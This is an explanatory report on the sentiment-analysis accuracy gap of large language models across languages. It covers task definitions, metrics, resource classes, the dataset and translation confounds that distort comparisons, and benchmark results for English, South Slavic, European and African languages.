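# Sentiment analysis by large language models across languages: how large the accuracy gap is and why it arises

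## Sentiment analysis, language models and what "low-resource" means

Sentiment analysis, also called opinion mining, is the automatic identification of the attitude a text expresses. In its most common form, a program labels the polarity of a review, tweet or survey answer as positive, negative or neutral. Early systems relied on lists of emotive words, or on small classifiers trained separately for each language and kind of text. Large language models learn from text in many languages, so a user can send the same request about a Bengali, a Dutch and an English review and get a label for each, but the three labels may not be equally reliable.

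Companies use sentiment analysis on reviews and survey answers to learn what customers like, and shoppers use the results to compare restaurants or laptops. Analysts also apply it to social media, news and medical text, where a wrong label can sometimes affect whoever wrote the text.

### From one label to four elements

Whole-text labelling assumes that a text expresses one sentiment about one topic. That assumption fails for "The pizza is delicious, but the service is terrible", an example from *A Survey on Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). If the only labels are positive, negative and neutral, "neutral" is probably the least bad choice, though it hides both opinions. Some annotation schemes add a fourth label, "conflict", for such cases.

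Aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA) instead identifies which features of a thing a text comments on and the sentiment towards each. It uses four elements. The aspect category comes from a list that researchers fix in advance, such as food, service and prices. The target is the word or phrase in the text that names the thing being judged, the opinion phrase is the wording that expresses the judgement, and polarity is the same as before. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (Fehle, Hellwig and colleagues, 2026) compares models on four ABSA tasks that require them to identify progressively more of these elements.

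| Task | What the program must return | Output for the pizza sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text labelling | one polarity | neutral (or conflict) |
| Aspect category detection (ACD) | category | food; service |
| Aspect category sentiment analysis (ACSA) | category, polarity | (food, positive); (service, negative) |
| Target aspect sentiment detection (TASD) | target, category, polarity | (pizza, food, positive); (service, service, negative) |
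| Aspect sentiment quad prediction (ASQP) | target, category, opinion phrase, polarity | (pizza, food, delicious, positive); (service, service, terrible, negative) |

"Service" appears twice in some outputs because the reviewer happened to use the same word as the category list. Some datasets replace polarity with continuous scores for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense).

Real reviews are messier than the pizza sentence, and a program may have to infer an opinion from a story. Much of the multilingual work uses restaurant reviews from a 2016 competition, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 5* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2016). In one English review, a customer wanted a drink that wasn't on the list, and the staff made it anyway. The annotators recorded a positive opinion about service, with "null" as the target because no word in the sentence names the service.

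In these data, "neutral" covers mildly positive and mildly negative opinions, so the label doesn't mean that the writer had no opinion. For example, a Russian reviewer writes that one can't say anything negative about the service, that the staff come over quickly and that everyone smiles. The official label is neutral, though many readers would have called the review positive.

Longer outputs are usually scored by exact match, so a prediction counts only if every element agrees with the human annotation. A program that returns "fish" where the annotator marked "fish dish" gets no credit, even if the rest of its answer is correct. If a program got each of the four elements right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get about 66% of quadruples right (0.9 to the fourth power).

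People also agree less when they have to label more elements together. When four annotators labelled the same 50 Spanish reviews for the 2016 competition, their agreement was 91% on targets and 88% on categories, but 80% on the combination of category, target and polarity. A low score on a long output is therefore partly due to the task, and scores from different rows of the table above aren't comparable.

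### Two kinds of model and three ways of using them

An encoder model converts a text into numbers that represent its content, and a small classifier on top uses those numbers to assign labels from a fixed set. Neither generates text. The two best-known multilingual encoder models are mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia, and XLM-R, which Facebook trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In Fehle and colleagues' encoder set-up, the labels are combinations such as "food:positive", and the classifier decides on each one separately. To find targets, an encoder model can instead label every token (a word or piece of a word that it processes as a unit). Either way, the classifier must be trained on labelled examples before it can do the task.

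An instruction-tuned model is a language model further trained to follow written instructions, so the user can define the task in words. It writes its answer one token at a time. For the restaurant reviews, Fehle and colleagues' prompt explains each element, lists the twelve permitted categories, specifies the output format and then gives the review. For "Good Food, Great Service, Average Prices (For the Strip)", the expected answer to the three-element task is Food and Service, both positive, plus a neutral opinion on prices with a null target.

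A model that generates text can give its answer in an unusable format. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Aspect Sentiment Quad Prediction as Paraphrase Generation*, trained such a model to turn a review into a sentence with a fixed pattern, such as "Food quality is bad because pasta is over-cooked", from which a short program extracts the four elements. When the model broke the pattern, they counted its answer as empty. A low score can therefore partly reflect formatting errors rather than misjudged sentiment.

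The ways of using a model differ mainly in how many labelled examples they need. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the instructions and the text to judge. Few-shot use adds labelled examples to the prompt, up to 50 in Fehle and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples and adjusts its internal parameters, which zero-shot and few-shot use leave unchanged. Fehle and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 1,162 labelled sentences per language and trained their encoder models on sets of the same size. A thousand labelled sentences is a modest number for German, but it can be more than exist in a smaller language.

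"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in this literature. Researchers who work with encoder models often use it when they train a model on labelled English text and test it on another language, such as Dutch. That model has seen thousands of labelled examples, but none in Dutch. In this report, "zero-shot" always means prompting a model without examples, and "cross-lingual transfer" means training on one language and testing on another.

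### Precision, recall and the two kinds of F1

Imagine 100 restaurant reviews, of which 60 are positive, 10 neutral and 30 negative according to human annotators. A program labels all of them, with these invented results:

| | Truly positive | Truly neutral | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted positive** | 54 | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| **Predicted neutral** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Predicted negative** | 4 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
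| **Total** | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Precision for a class is the share of the program's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54/72 = 0.75 | 54/60 = 0.90 | 0.82 |
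| Neutral | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Negative | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 0.67 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, 0.59 here, so the ten neutral reviews together count as much as the sixty positive ones. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing one score, which is 0.74 here. When every text gets exactly one label, as in this example, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of texts labeled correctly, as Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. A program that labeled every review positive would score 0.60 on accuracy and 0.25 on macro-F1, which is why many researchers prefer macro-F1 when one class dominates.

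Two different formulas go by the name macro-F1. Some papers average the precisions and the recalls first and then take the harmonic mean of the two. For the table above, that gives 0.61 instead of 0.59. The difference is small here, but Opitz notes that it can reach 0.5 in extreme cases, and papers don't always state which formula they used.

Opitz also shows that recall is the only one of these measures that does not depend on the mix of classes in the test set. If the same program, with the same error rates on each class, were tested on a set with twice as many negative reviews, its precision, F1 scores and accuracy would all change.

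In ABSA a program can report any number of opinions, so micro-F1 and accuracy differ. If a program returns three quadruples for the pizza sentence and one of them matches one of the annotators' two, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. Micro-F1 adds up the matched, returned and annotated quadruples over the whole test set before dividing. Pontiki and colleagues scored categories and targets in this way, but for polarity they gave competitors the correct categories and reported accuracy. The polarity scores from that competition therefore don't measure how well a program finds the opinions.

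### Resource classes

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. The usual way to make this precise comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted 2,485 languages into six classes. It used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text, and the number of entries in two catalogues of language data, LDC and ELRA, as a measure of labelled datasets.

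| Class | Nickname | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually no text | Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
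| 4 | Underdogs | text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Models learn a language from unlabelled text, but researchers need labelled data to fine-tune and test them. In a class 1 language, a model may work tolerably well or very badly, and there may be no labelled dataset to test it on.

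The number of speakers a language has predicts its class poorly. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch and Somali, which had about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

Bengali is the more striking case because it has roughly 285 million speakers but makes up under 0.5% of web content, against about 49.5% for English, according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026). It is in class 3, while Italian, with 64.8 million speakers in the language list of *Skill Issue* (2026), is in class 4. Neighbouring languages can also be in very different classes. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, lists Hindi in class 4 and Assamese, which shares a script with Bengali, in class 1.

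Wealth explains some of this. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) found a moderate correlation, 0.56, between the estimated economic output of a language's speakers and the number of Wikipedia articles in that language.

The same paper shows why the classes shouldn't be relied on too heavily. LDC and ELRA charge for many datasets and miss a lot of work from poorer institutions, so Ranathunga and de Silva sorted the languages again with datasets from Hugging Face, a free repository, included. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh moved from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. A class can also group very different languages together. Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is supported by Google Translate, by mBERT or XLM-R, and by Facebook's interface, shared class 1 with Gorontalo, which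 has a million speakers and is supported by none of them.

The classes are also old by the standards of the field. *BYOL* (2026) replaces them with word counts from a cleaned web archive, reserving "high-resource" for languages with more than 100 billion words. Icelandic does well by that measure despite having few speakers, while Saraiki, which has millions, does not. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses the classes only as a secondary check, on the grounds that they predate GPT-4 and rate several languages too low. Its main criteria are a language's share of recent Common Crawl pages, its digital tools (such as spellcheckers and machine translation) and its institutional support.

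Most studies still use the 2020 classes, often merged into three groups. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (2025), for example, counts Czech and Hindi as high-resource, Bengali as mid and Lao as low. Other researchers, including Roy and Roy, treat Bengali as a low-resource language. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore depends a good deal on which languages a study puts in that group.

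## What a comparison between languages measures

Suppose a model labels 89% of a set of English reviews correctly and 80% of a set in language B. The model may understand language B less well, but the scores also depend on which texts researchers collected, who labelled them, how good any translation was and how a script extracted labels from the model's answers. Each of these four factors can produce a gap by itself.

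### Class mixes

A classifier's accuracy can differ between two languages solely because the test sets contain different shares of neutral texts. For example, a hypothetical classifier could have a recall of 0.925 on positive and negative texts and 0.6 on neutral ones, in both English and language B. Its accuracy is the average of these recalls, weighted by how common each class is. If 10% of the English texts are neutral, its accuracy in English is 0.9 × 0.925 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.89. If 40% of the texts in language B are neutral, its accuracy there is 0.6 × 0.925 + 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.80.

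The share of neutral texts differs this much in real datasets. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, published over 1.6 million hand-labelled tweets in 13 European languages. About 21% of the Slovak tweets are neutral, compared with 46% of the English and 55% of the German ones. The invented classifier would have an accuracy of 0.86 in Slovak, 0.78 in English and 0.75 in German.

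The mix of positive, negative and neutral texts in a dataset depends partly on how researchers search for them. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages. Twitter's language filter supported only one of these languages, Amharic, so the researchers searched mostly by country and by word lists. Lists of very common words sometimes brought in too many neutral tweets, so they also used lists of positive and negative words. This gives a more even mix, but the tweets are probably also easier to classify, because each one contains a word with an obvious sentiment.

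Even within a single corpus, the mix of sentiment labels can differ between languages. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) uses 7,000 tweets in each of three South African languages, and 49% of the English tweets are negative, compared with 32% in Sepedi and 31% in Setswana. A program that leans towards "negative" would therefore appear most accurate in English.

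Researchers can remove most of this effect by reporting recall for each class, or the unweighted average of the recalls, which is 0.82 in both languages for the invented classifier. This assumes that neutral texts are equally hard in both languages, which may not be true.

### Topics and kinds of text

The subject of a text can affect a classifier's score as much as its language does. Mozetič and colleagues scored their classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their general English classifier, trained on about 90,000 tweets, scored 0.52 on tweets like those in its training data but only 0.24 on English tweets about environmental issues. A classifier trained on 20,000 environmental tweets scored 0.40. The gap between 0.24 and 0.40 is larger than the gap between the general English classifier's 0.52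 and the Slovak classifier's 0.46.

The ranking was reversed on accuracy, where the general classifier scored 0.60 and the specialised one 0.56. About 60% of the environmental tweets are neutral, so a program that called every tweet neutral would have been as accurate as the general classifier.

News can also distort a comparison between languages. The English tweets all date from September 2014 and the Portuguese ones from October to December 2013. In November 2013 the Portuguese government approved new austerity measures, and many angry tweets followed. The Portuguese classifier's score had reached 0.39 after 50,000 tweets, but it then fell sharply and took another 100,000 tweets to recover. The English and Portuguese results therefore differ in period as well as language, and the Portuguese period included a political crisis.

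These were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that learns only from its labelled examples. Large language models are trained on text about far more subjects, so a change of topic probably lowers their accuracy less.

### Disagreement between annotators

Every score measures agreement with human labels, so inconsistent labels lower it. Mozetič and colleagues had people label about 15% of the same European tweets twice. Pairs of annotators agreed at an alpha of 0.61 in English, 0.57 in Polish, 0.49 in Slovenian and 0.37 in Bulgarian. The classifiers scored 0.52, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.38 in the same languages. They conclude that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit for a classifier, although they consider it a poor guide when agreement is below 0.4.

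Although Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, the classifier did barely better than chance on the Spanish tweets in these data, and agreement between annotators was 0.12. A single person had labelled over 95% of those tweets and often chose a different label when given the same tweet again (an alpha of 0.24). *Cross-lingual Transfer of Sentiment Classifiers* (2020), a later comparison, leaves out the Spanish and Albanian tweets for this reason.

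Croatian and Serbian come close to a controlled experiment because the two languages are hard to tell apart in a short tweet. One consistent annotator labelled all the Croatian tweets, while eleven people of mixed reliability labelled the Serbian ones. The Croatian classifier scored 0.59 and the Serbian one about 0.33. This gap probably reflects the difference in labelling more than any difference in how hard the languages are to process. The Croatian score is also somewhat inflated, since the classifier had to learn only one person's labelling habits.

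In AfriSenti, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 on a different scale, except in Oromo, where it was lower. The rules for settling disagreements also varied. For most of the languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the researchers discarded any tweet that received three different labels. For Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, two people labelled each tweet and a more experienced third person settled disagreements. The second rule keeps some hard tweets that the first would remove, so the test sets for these three languages are probably a little harder for reasons unrelated to language.

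### Faults in translations and scoring scripts

Translating one test into many languages removes the differences in topic and class mix, but it creates other problems. A clear example is MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Developers often use it to show how multilingual their models are. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models on it in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but 80.0% in French. Most of the other models also did badly in French, so the researchers examined the test itself.

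One widely used scoring script deleted commas and read every full stop as a decimal point. If a model answered "2.000" in French, meaning two thousand, the script counted it as 2. It also failed when models wrote their answers in Bengali digits.

The problems themselves were also faulty. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version asks how many are. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". Peter and colleagues rewrote the script, retranslated the problems that most of the strong models got wrong, and clarified 22 of the English originals. The table shows three gaps to English, in percentage points, before and after these corrections.

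| Model and language | Original test | Scoring corrected | Scoring and problems corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

The corrections left GPT-5 with a French gap of three problems out of 250. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best and worst languages differed by only 1.2 to 2.0 points after the corrections, and English wasn't the best language for any of them. But the corrections barely changed the Swahili gap of GPT OSS 20B, a much smaller model, so that gap is probably real.

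Peter and colleagues checked each new translation by asking models to solve it. If the models failed, the researchers translated it again or reworded an ambiguous original. This process is partly why the strongest models show only a small remaining gap. The scoring correction isn't affected by this process, and for GPT-5 in French it accounts for ten points on its own.

The corrected test is also too easy to separate the best models. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic tasks of adjustable difficulty, models scored nearly 100% in every language on the easy versions. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty and remained after checks for translation errors.

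Other recent work also finds that translation faults explain only part of the gap. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) links translation errors to lower accuracy even after controlling for whether the model solved the English version. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, into ten languages. They attribute 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to failures by the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the grading program. Among tasks that the model always solved in English and never in the other language, translation defects accounted for about 55%, so studying only these tasks would have exaggerated the role of translation.

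Sentiment tests can have similar faults. A model might be marked wrong for answering "pozytywny" to a Polish prompt when the scoring script accepts only "positive", or for writing a valence score as "7,5" with a decimal comma. Translation is a bigger worry than in mathematics, because a loosely translated maths problem often keeps the same answer, while a loosely translated complaint may no longer sound angry. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, found that about half of Google Translate's versions of emotional Chinese posts failed to preserve the emotion. Common causes were negation, abbreviations and words with several meanings, all of which make social media posts hard to translate, though current systems probably do better.

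Researchers who translate a sentiment dataset often copy the labels from the original. If one translation in ten has become neutral but keeps its "positive" or "negative" label, a model that classifies every text correctly will score 90%. For *NollySenti* (2023), a set of Nigerian film reviews, annotators checked over 100 machine-translated sentences, rating translation quality separately from whether the sentiment had survived. Some Yoruba and Igbo translations had lost the sentiment, while others were wrong but kept it, so a general measure of translation quality can't replace a separate check of sentiment.

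### Test items seen in training

A model may have been trained on the test and could have learned the answers. Peter and colleagues suspect this happened with the English problems behind MGSM, which come from an older and very popular set. If the English version of a test has circulated more widely than its translations, English scores rise and the gap looks larger than it is. Sentiment datasets face the same risk, since the English restaurant reviews from the 2016 competition have been available for a decade.

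Prior exposure can also hide a gap if a model recognises a translated text and answers from what it memorised of the English original. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers don't publish their training data. They can compare texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, but this shows only which texts the training data could have included.

### Three ways to build a test

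Researchers compare languages with three kinds of test, which differ in how many of these influences they control.

| Design | The same in every language | Can still differ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate native datasets | nothing by design | topic, period, class mix, meaning of the labels, annotators | gaps between languages are hard to interpret |
| One method in several languages | text type, meaning of the labels, scoring | topic, class mix, annotator quality | annotators for every language |
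| Parallel translations | content, and therefore topic and class mix | translation quality, naturalness | translators and checkers, unnatural wording |

Separate native datasets take little work to use because they already exist, and they contain what people really wrote. They work well for comparing two models on Swahili tweets, since both are tested on the same tweets, but poorly for finding out whether a model is better at English than at Swahili.

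AfriSenti, the European tweets, and ParlaSent, a set of sentences from parliamentary debates, use the second design. This design takes a lot of labor. For the European tweets, 83 annotators did an estimated 38 person-months of work, and much of the work on the Spanish part was wasted. Using the same method in every language also doesn't guarantee comparable texts, as the search lists and the austerity tweets show.

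Parallel translations control for the most differences between test sets. Examples include NusaX, which covers local languages of Indonesia, and a set of restaurant reviews in Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar. But nobody wrote the translated texts to express an opinion. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) shows that translation can shift the overall sentiment of a text, and that machine translation also narrows its range of meaning. A translated review still describes the dishes and habits of the country it came from, and it usually lacks the slang and mixed languages of real posts. Such a test could make the target language look harder than it is because the wording is odd, or easier because the text is tidier than what its speakers post online.

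### An aligned comparison in 18 languages

In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (August 2026), da Silva and Eicher used the parallel design with human translations. They took articles that Jehovah's Witnesses write in English and translate into many languages, and gave five models each article in 18 languages. The questions and answers were always in English, so the models couldn't lose points for writing poorly in languages such as Fon or Aymara. The models answered 6,108 questions on a sample of 150 articles, out of 23,091 questions on 559 articles in the full collection.

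The score was the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. On the harder open-ended questions, it averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.395 when it was in Portuguese, a gap of 0.061. The average gap to English across the 16 other languages was 0.077, so they scored on average 0.016 lower than Portuguese.

Whether 0.077 or 0.016 is the better estimate depends on why the models lose so much in Portuguese, and part of the reason may be the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its words, which are likely to match the English reference answer, while a model that reads the Portuguese version has to translate and gets no credit for a synonym. Da Silva and Eicher report that measures based on meaning reduce this penalty but don't remove the gap. Some of the loss seems real, because people who compared pairs of answers without knowing the article's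 language preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 cases. The net figure avoids the scoring problem, but it also subtracts any real loss of understanding in Portuguese.

The results behind the net average differed widely. Ayacucho Quechua was 0.059 behind Portuguese, Aymara 0.048 and Fon 0.043, while Swahili was 0.016 ahead. The gap to English was about twice as large on questions the publisher wrote for human readers (0.152) as on questions a model generated.

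In a small control experiment, four of the models answered 36 questions without seeing any article and scored 0.285. Giving them the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and only 0.006 in Fon. Comparing the Fon score of 0.29 with the score without an article shows that the models got almost nothing out of the text.

Da Silva and Eicher also checked whether prior exposure to the articles affected the gap. It was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training cutoff and 0.086 for later ones. The difference is barely distinguishable from zero, but it suggests that testing on texts that may have been in the training data understates the gap.

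Neither this study nor *Mind the Gap... or Not?* tests sentiment. Their results may not carry over, because a model can fail a maths problem or a comprehension question for reasons unrelated to tone. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) attributes most errors on a translated maths competition to faulty logic or calculation, and few to misreading the question. Sentiment analysis depends mostly on understanding the text, so a weakness in a language could matter more. An equally careful sentiment test would need native speakers to label every translation without seeing the original label.

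## The gap when whole texts are labelled

When a model assigns one label to a whole text, it usually scores 2 to 12 points lower in other well-covered languages than in English. In African languages, the gap ranges from zero to more than 25 points, depending on the model and the test. Gaps in opinion extraction are larger.

### Parliamentary debates

The best-matched comparison uses ParlaSent, the set of sentences from parliamentary debates. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested nine large language models on 2,600 English sentences from the British parliament, 1,336 in Croatian, 1,074 in Serbian and 190 in Bosnian. The ParlaSent team picked the sentences at random, labelled them on a six-level scale, and then reduced the labels to positive, neutral and negative.

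All prompts were zero-shot and in English. They described the task and the three labels, then gave the sentence in its original language. The models had to answer with a single digit, which limits formatting errors. The table gives English macro-F1 minus the average for the three South Slavic languages, in points. The last column gives the same difference for a harder task, assigning parliamentary speeches to one of 22 topics.

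| Model | Release | Languages, according to the developer | English lead, sentiment | English lead, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | few details | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | few details | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | over 400 in training | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | over 140 | 5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 8, none of them South Slavic | 5 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2025 | few details | 7 | 9 |
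| Qwen 3 32B | 2025 | 119 in training | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 version | few details | 7 | 3 |

The ninth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did so much worse than the rest that the researchers left it out of this comparison.

Surprisingly, Llama 3.3 loses no more accuracy in South Slavic languages than Gemma 3 does, and less than Qwen 3, even though Meta lists only English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai as supported. A list of supported languages is a developer's promise about quality, and the training text can include other languages. Llama's web text probably included a fair amount of Croatian and Serbian.

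A small gap doesn't mean that a model is good. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap on topics because it was almost as weak in English as in other languages, and it ranked ninth of the ten systems across all the tests.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also ran an encoder model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled parliamentary sentences in seven languages, including all four tested here. Only GPT-3.5 and the DeepSeek model consistently scored below it on sentiment. For these languages, then, prompting a good general model is probably no less accurate than using a purpose-built classifier, though it is slower and costs more.

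Part of the remaining gap arises because the test sets have different class mixes. Positive sentences make up 27% of the English set but only 15% to 18% of the South Slavic ones. A classifier that got 80% of each class right in every language, and split its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.80 in English and 0.78 on average in the three South Slavic languages. This difference of 1.7 points could account for nearly all of GPT-5's gap.

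The Bosnian set is also tiny, with about 28 positive sentences. These determine a third of the Bosnian macro-F1, which presumably counts as much in the average as the Croatian score. For a model with an accuracy of 75%, the random choice of sentences for the four test sets could move the gap by about three points in either direction. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is therefore too small to rely on, but the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 is probably real.

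Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are closely related and together have a lot of text, so these results may not hold for smaller South Slavic languages or for dialects. The same group now runs a public dashboard, which Kuzman Pungeršek (2026) announced in *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages*. It tracks newly released models on sentiment and other tasks, so readers can use it to check whether the ParlaSent gap keeps shrinking.

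EuroEval, a benchmark for European languages, is less useful for measuring the gap because its sentiment scores aren't comparable across languages. It later added European Portuguese, as duarteocarmo describes in *A Benchmark for language models on European Portuguese*. The Portuguese sentiment test is a translation of an English set of sentences from film reviews, while other languages have native datasets.

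### Reviews in eleven languages

*Bridging resource gaps in cross-lingual sentiment analysis* (Chen, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scores about 84% in English and 67% in Polish. The Polish figure is widely repeated as the score for low-resource languages, but Polish has plenty of digital text. Chen classes it as "fewer-resource", a category that also covers medium-resource languages and, in places, Chinese.

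The table lists zero-shot F1 scores for two OpenAI models on MultiEmo, a collection of reviews of hotels, medical care, products and schools, each labelled positive, negative, neutral or ambivalent. The scores seem to be averages weighted by class size.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | Gap to English | GPT-4 | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | | 84.4 | |
| French | 68.2 | 11.8 | 82.1 | 2.3 |
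| Russian | 69.2 | 10.8 | 81.6 | 2.8 |
| Japanese | 75.4 | 4.6 | 81.4 | 3.0 |
| German | 74.0 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 4.2 |
| Spanish | 67.4 | 12.6 | 79.7 | 4.7 |
| Italian | 72.2 | 7.8 | 79.5 | 4.9 |
| Portuguese | 63.1 | 16.9 | 78.9 | 5.5 |
| Chinese | 71.0 | 9.0 | 73.3 | 11.1 |
| Dutch | 62.5 | 17.5 | 70.8 | 13.6 |
| Polish | 59.5 | 20.5 | 67.2 | 17.2 |

GPT-4's average gap over the ten other languages is 6.9 points, or 5.8 without Polish. The ranking of the languages doesn't follow the amount of text available in each very closely. Dutch does much worse than Portuguese, and Chinese, which has far more text than either, does worse than Italian.

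Kocoń, Miłkowski and Kanclerz built MultiEmo in 2021 by collecting and labelling Polish reviews, then machine-translating them into the other ten languages. Because the Polish texts are the originals, bad translation can't explain the low Polish score. A more likely explanation is that the translation software tidied up the other ten versions. If so, the 17 points partly measure the difference between what customers write and what a translation program produces.

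Most of the Polish gap comes from the ambivalent label. GPT-4's F1 on ambivalent reviews is 61 in English and 16 in Polish, while its gaps on the other three labels are between 6 and 13 points. Without the ambivalent label, the average gap is 9 points instead of 18.

The sample was also small. MultiEmo has 820 test reviews per language, but the GPT accuracies are almost all multiples of 1/102. GPT-4's accuracy of 84.31% in English is 86 reviews out of 102, and its 72.55% in Polish is 74 out of 102, a difference of twelve reviews. If the two samples are treated as independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points.

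Labelled examples also shrink the gap. With a few in the prompt, GPT-4's Polish gap falls to 12 points, and Meta's Llama 3 does slightly better in Polish than in English. After fine-tuning on thousands of reviews, Llama 3 scores 93.6 in Polish and 92.8 in English. So the Polish reviews aren't inherently harder to classify. Without examples, the models probably drew the line between "ambivalent" and the other labels in a different place than the annotators did.

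### German, Amharic and Hausa

Yimam, Belay and colleagues (2026), in *SAINT*, cover languages with a wider range of resources. They collected about 1,500 texts each in Amharic, English and German and about 1,900 in Hausa, and held back roughly 450 to 560 per language as a test set. They report weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by how common the class is. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the score with three examples in the prompt.

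| Model | German | English | Amharic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 / 80.0 | 72.1 / 72.7 | 76.9 / 79.8 | 66.7 / 66.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4 / 78.7 | 71.8 / 71.2 | 71.4 / 75.4 | 51.5 / 63.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7 / 79.6 | 72.5 / 71.0 | 73.2 / 75.2 | 46.0 / 54.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 80.4 | 52.7 / 69.8 | 71.8 / 78.3 | 52.8 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.3 / 75.9 | 65.7 / 67.1 | 43.8 / 44.4 | 41.0 / 66.6 |

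All five models do better in German than in English, by 7 to 28 points zero-shot. Three of the five also do better in Amharic. The four datasets differ in topic, so we can't conclude from these scores that the models understand German or Amharic better than English. The English posts are all about opposition to vaccination, and they mix opinions with personal stories and advertising. The German posts cover politics, social debates and culture.

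The Amharic scores are also less impressive than they look. BERT-base, an encoder model trained on English text, scored 67.72 in Amharic after fine-tuning. A program that gave every text the same label would get exactly that score if 352 of the 454 test texts carried the label, so BERT-base had probably learned only to give the most common label. GPT-4o-mini's 76.9 is therefore about nine points better than a program that can't read Amharic, and Qwen3 scored far below such a program. Giving every text the same label would probably score much lower in English, where encoder models fine-tuned on all four languages together scored only 51 to 61.

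In Hausa, four of the five models score below 55 without examples, and the gap to English is 20 to 27 points for three of them. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from poor understanding of Hausa. Yimam and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT model, previously trained on German text, on about 1,100 labelled Hausa comments. It scored 87.7, about 20 points above the best large language model. A German model can't have understood much Hausa, so the labels must follow patterns that are easy to learn from examples, such as a few recurring words. One native speaker labelled all the Hausa texts, which probably made the labels easier to learn, as with the Croatian tweets.

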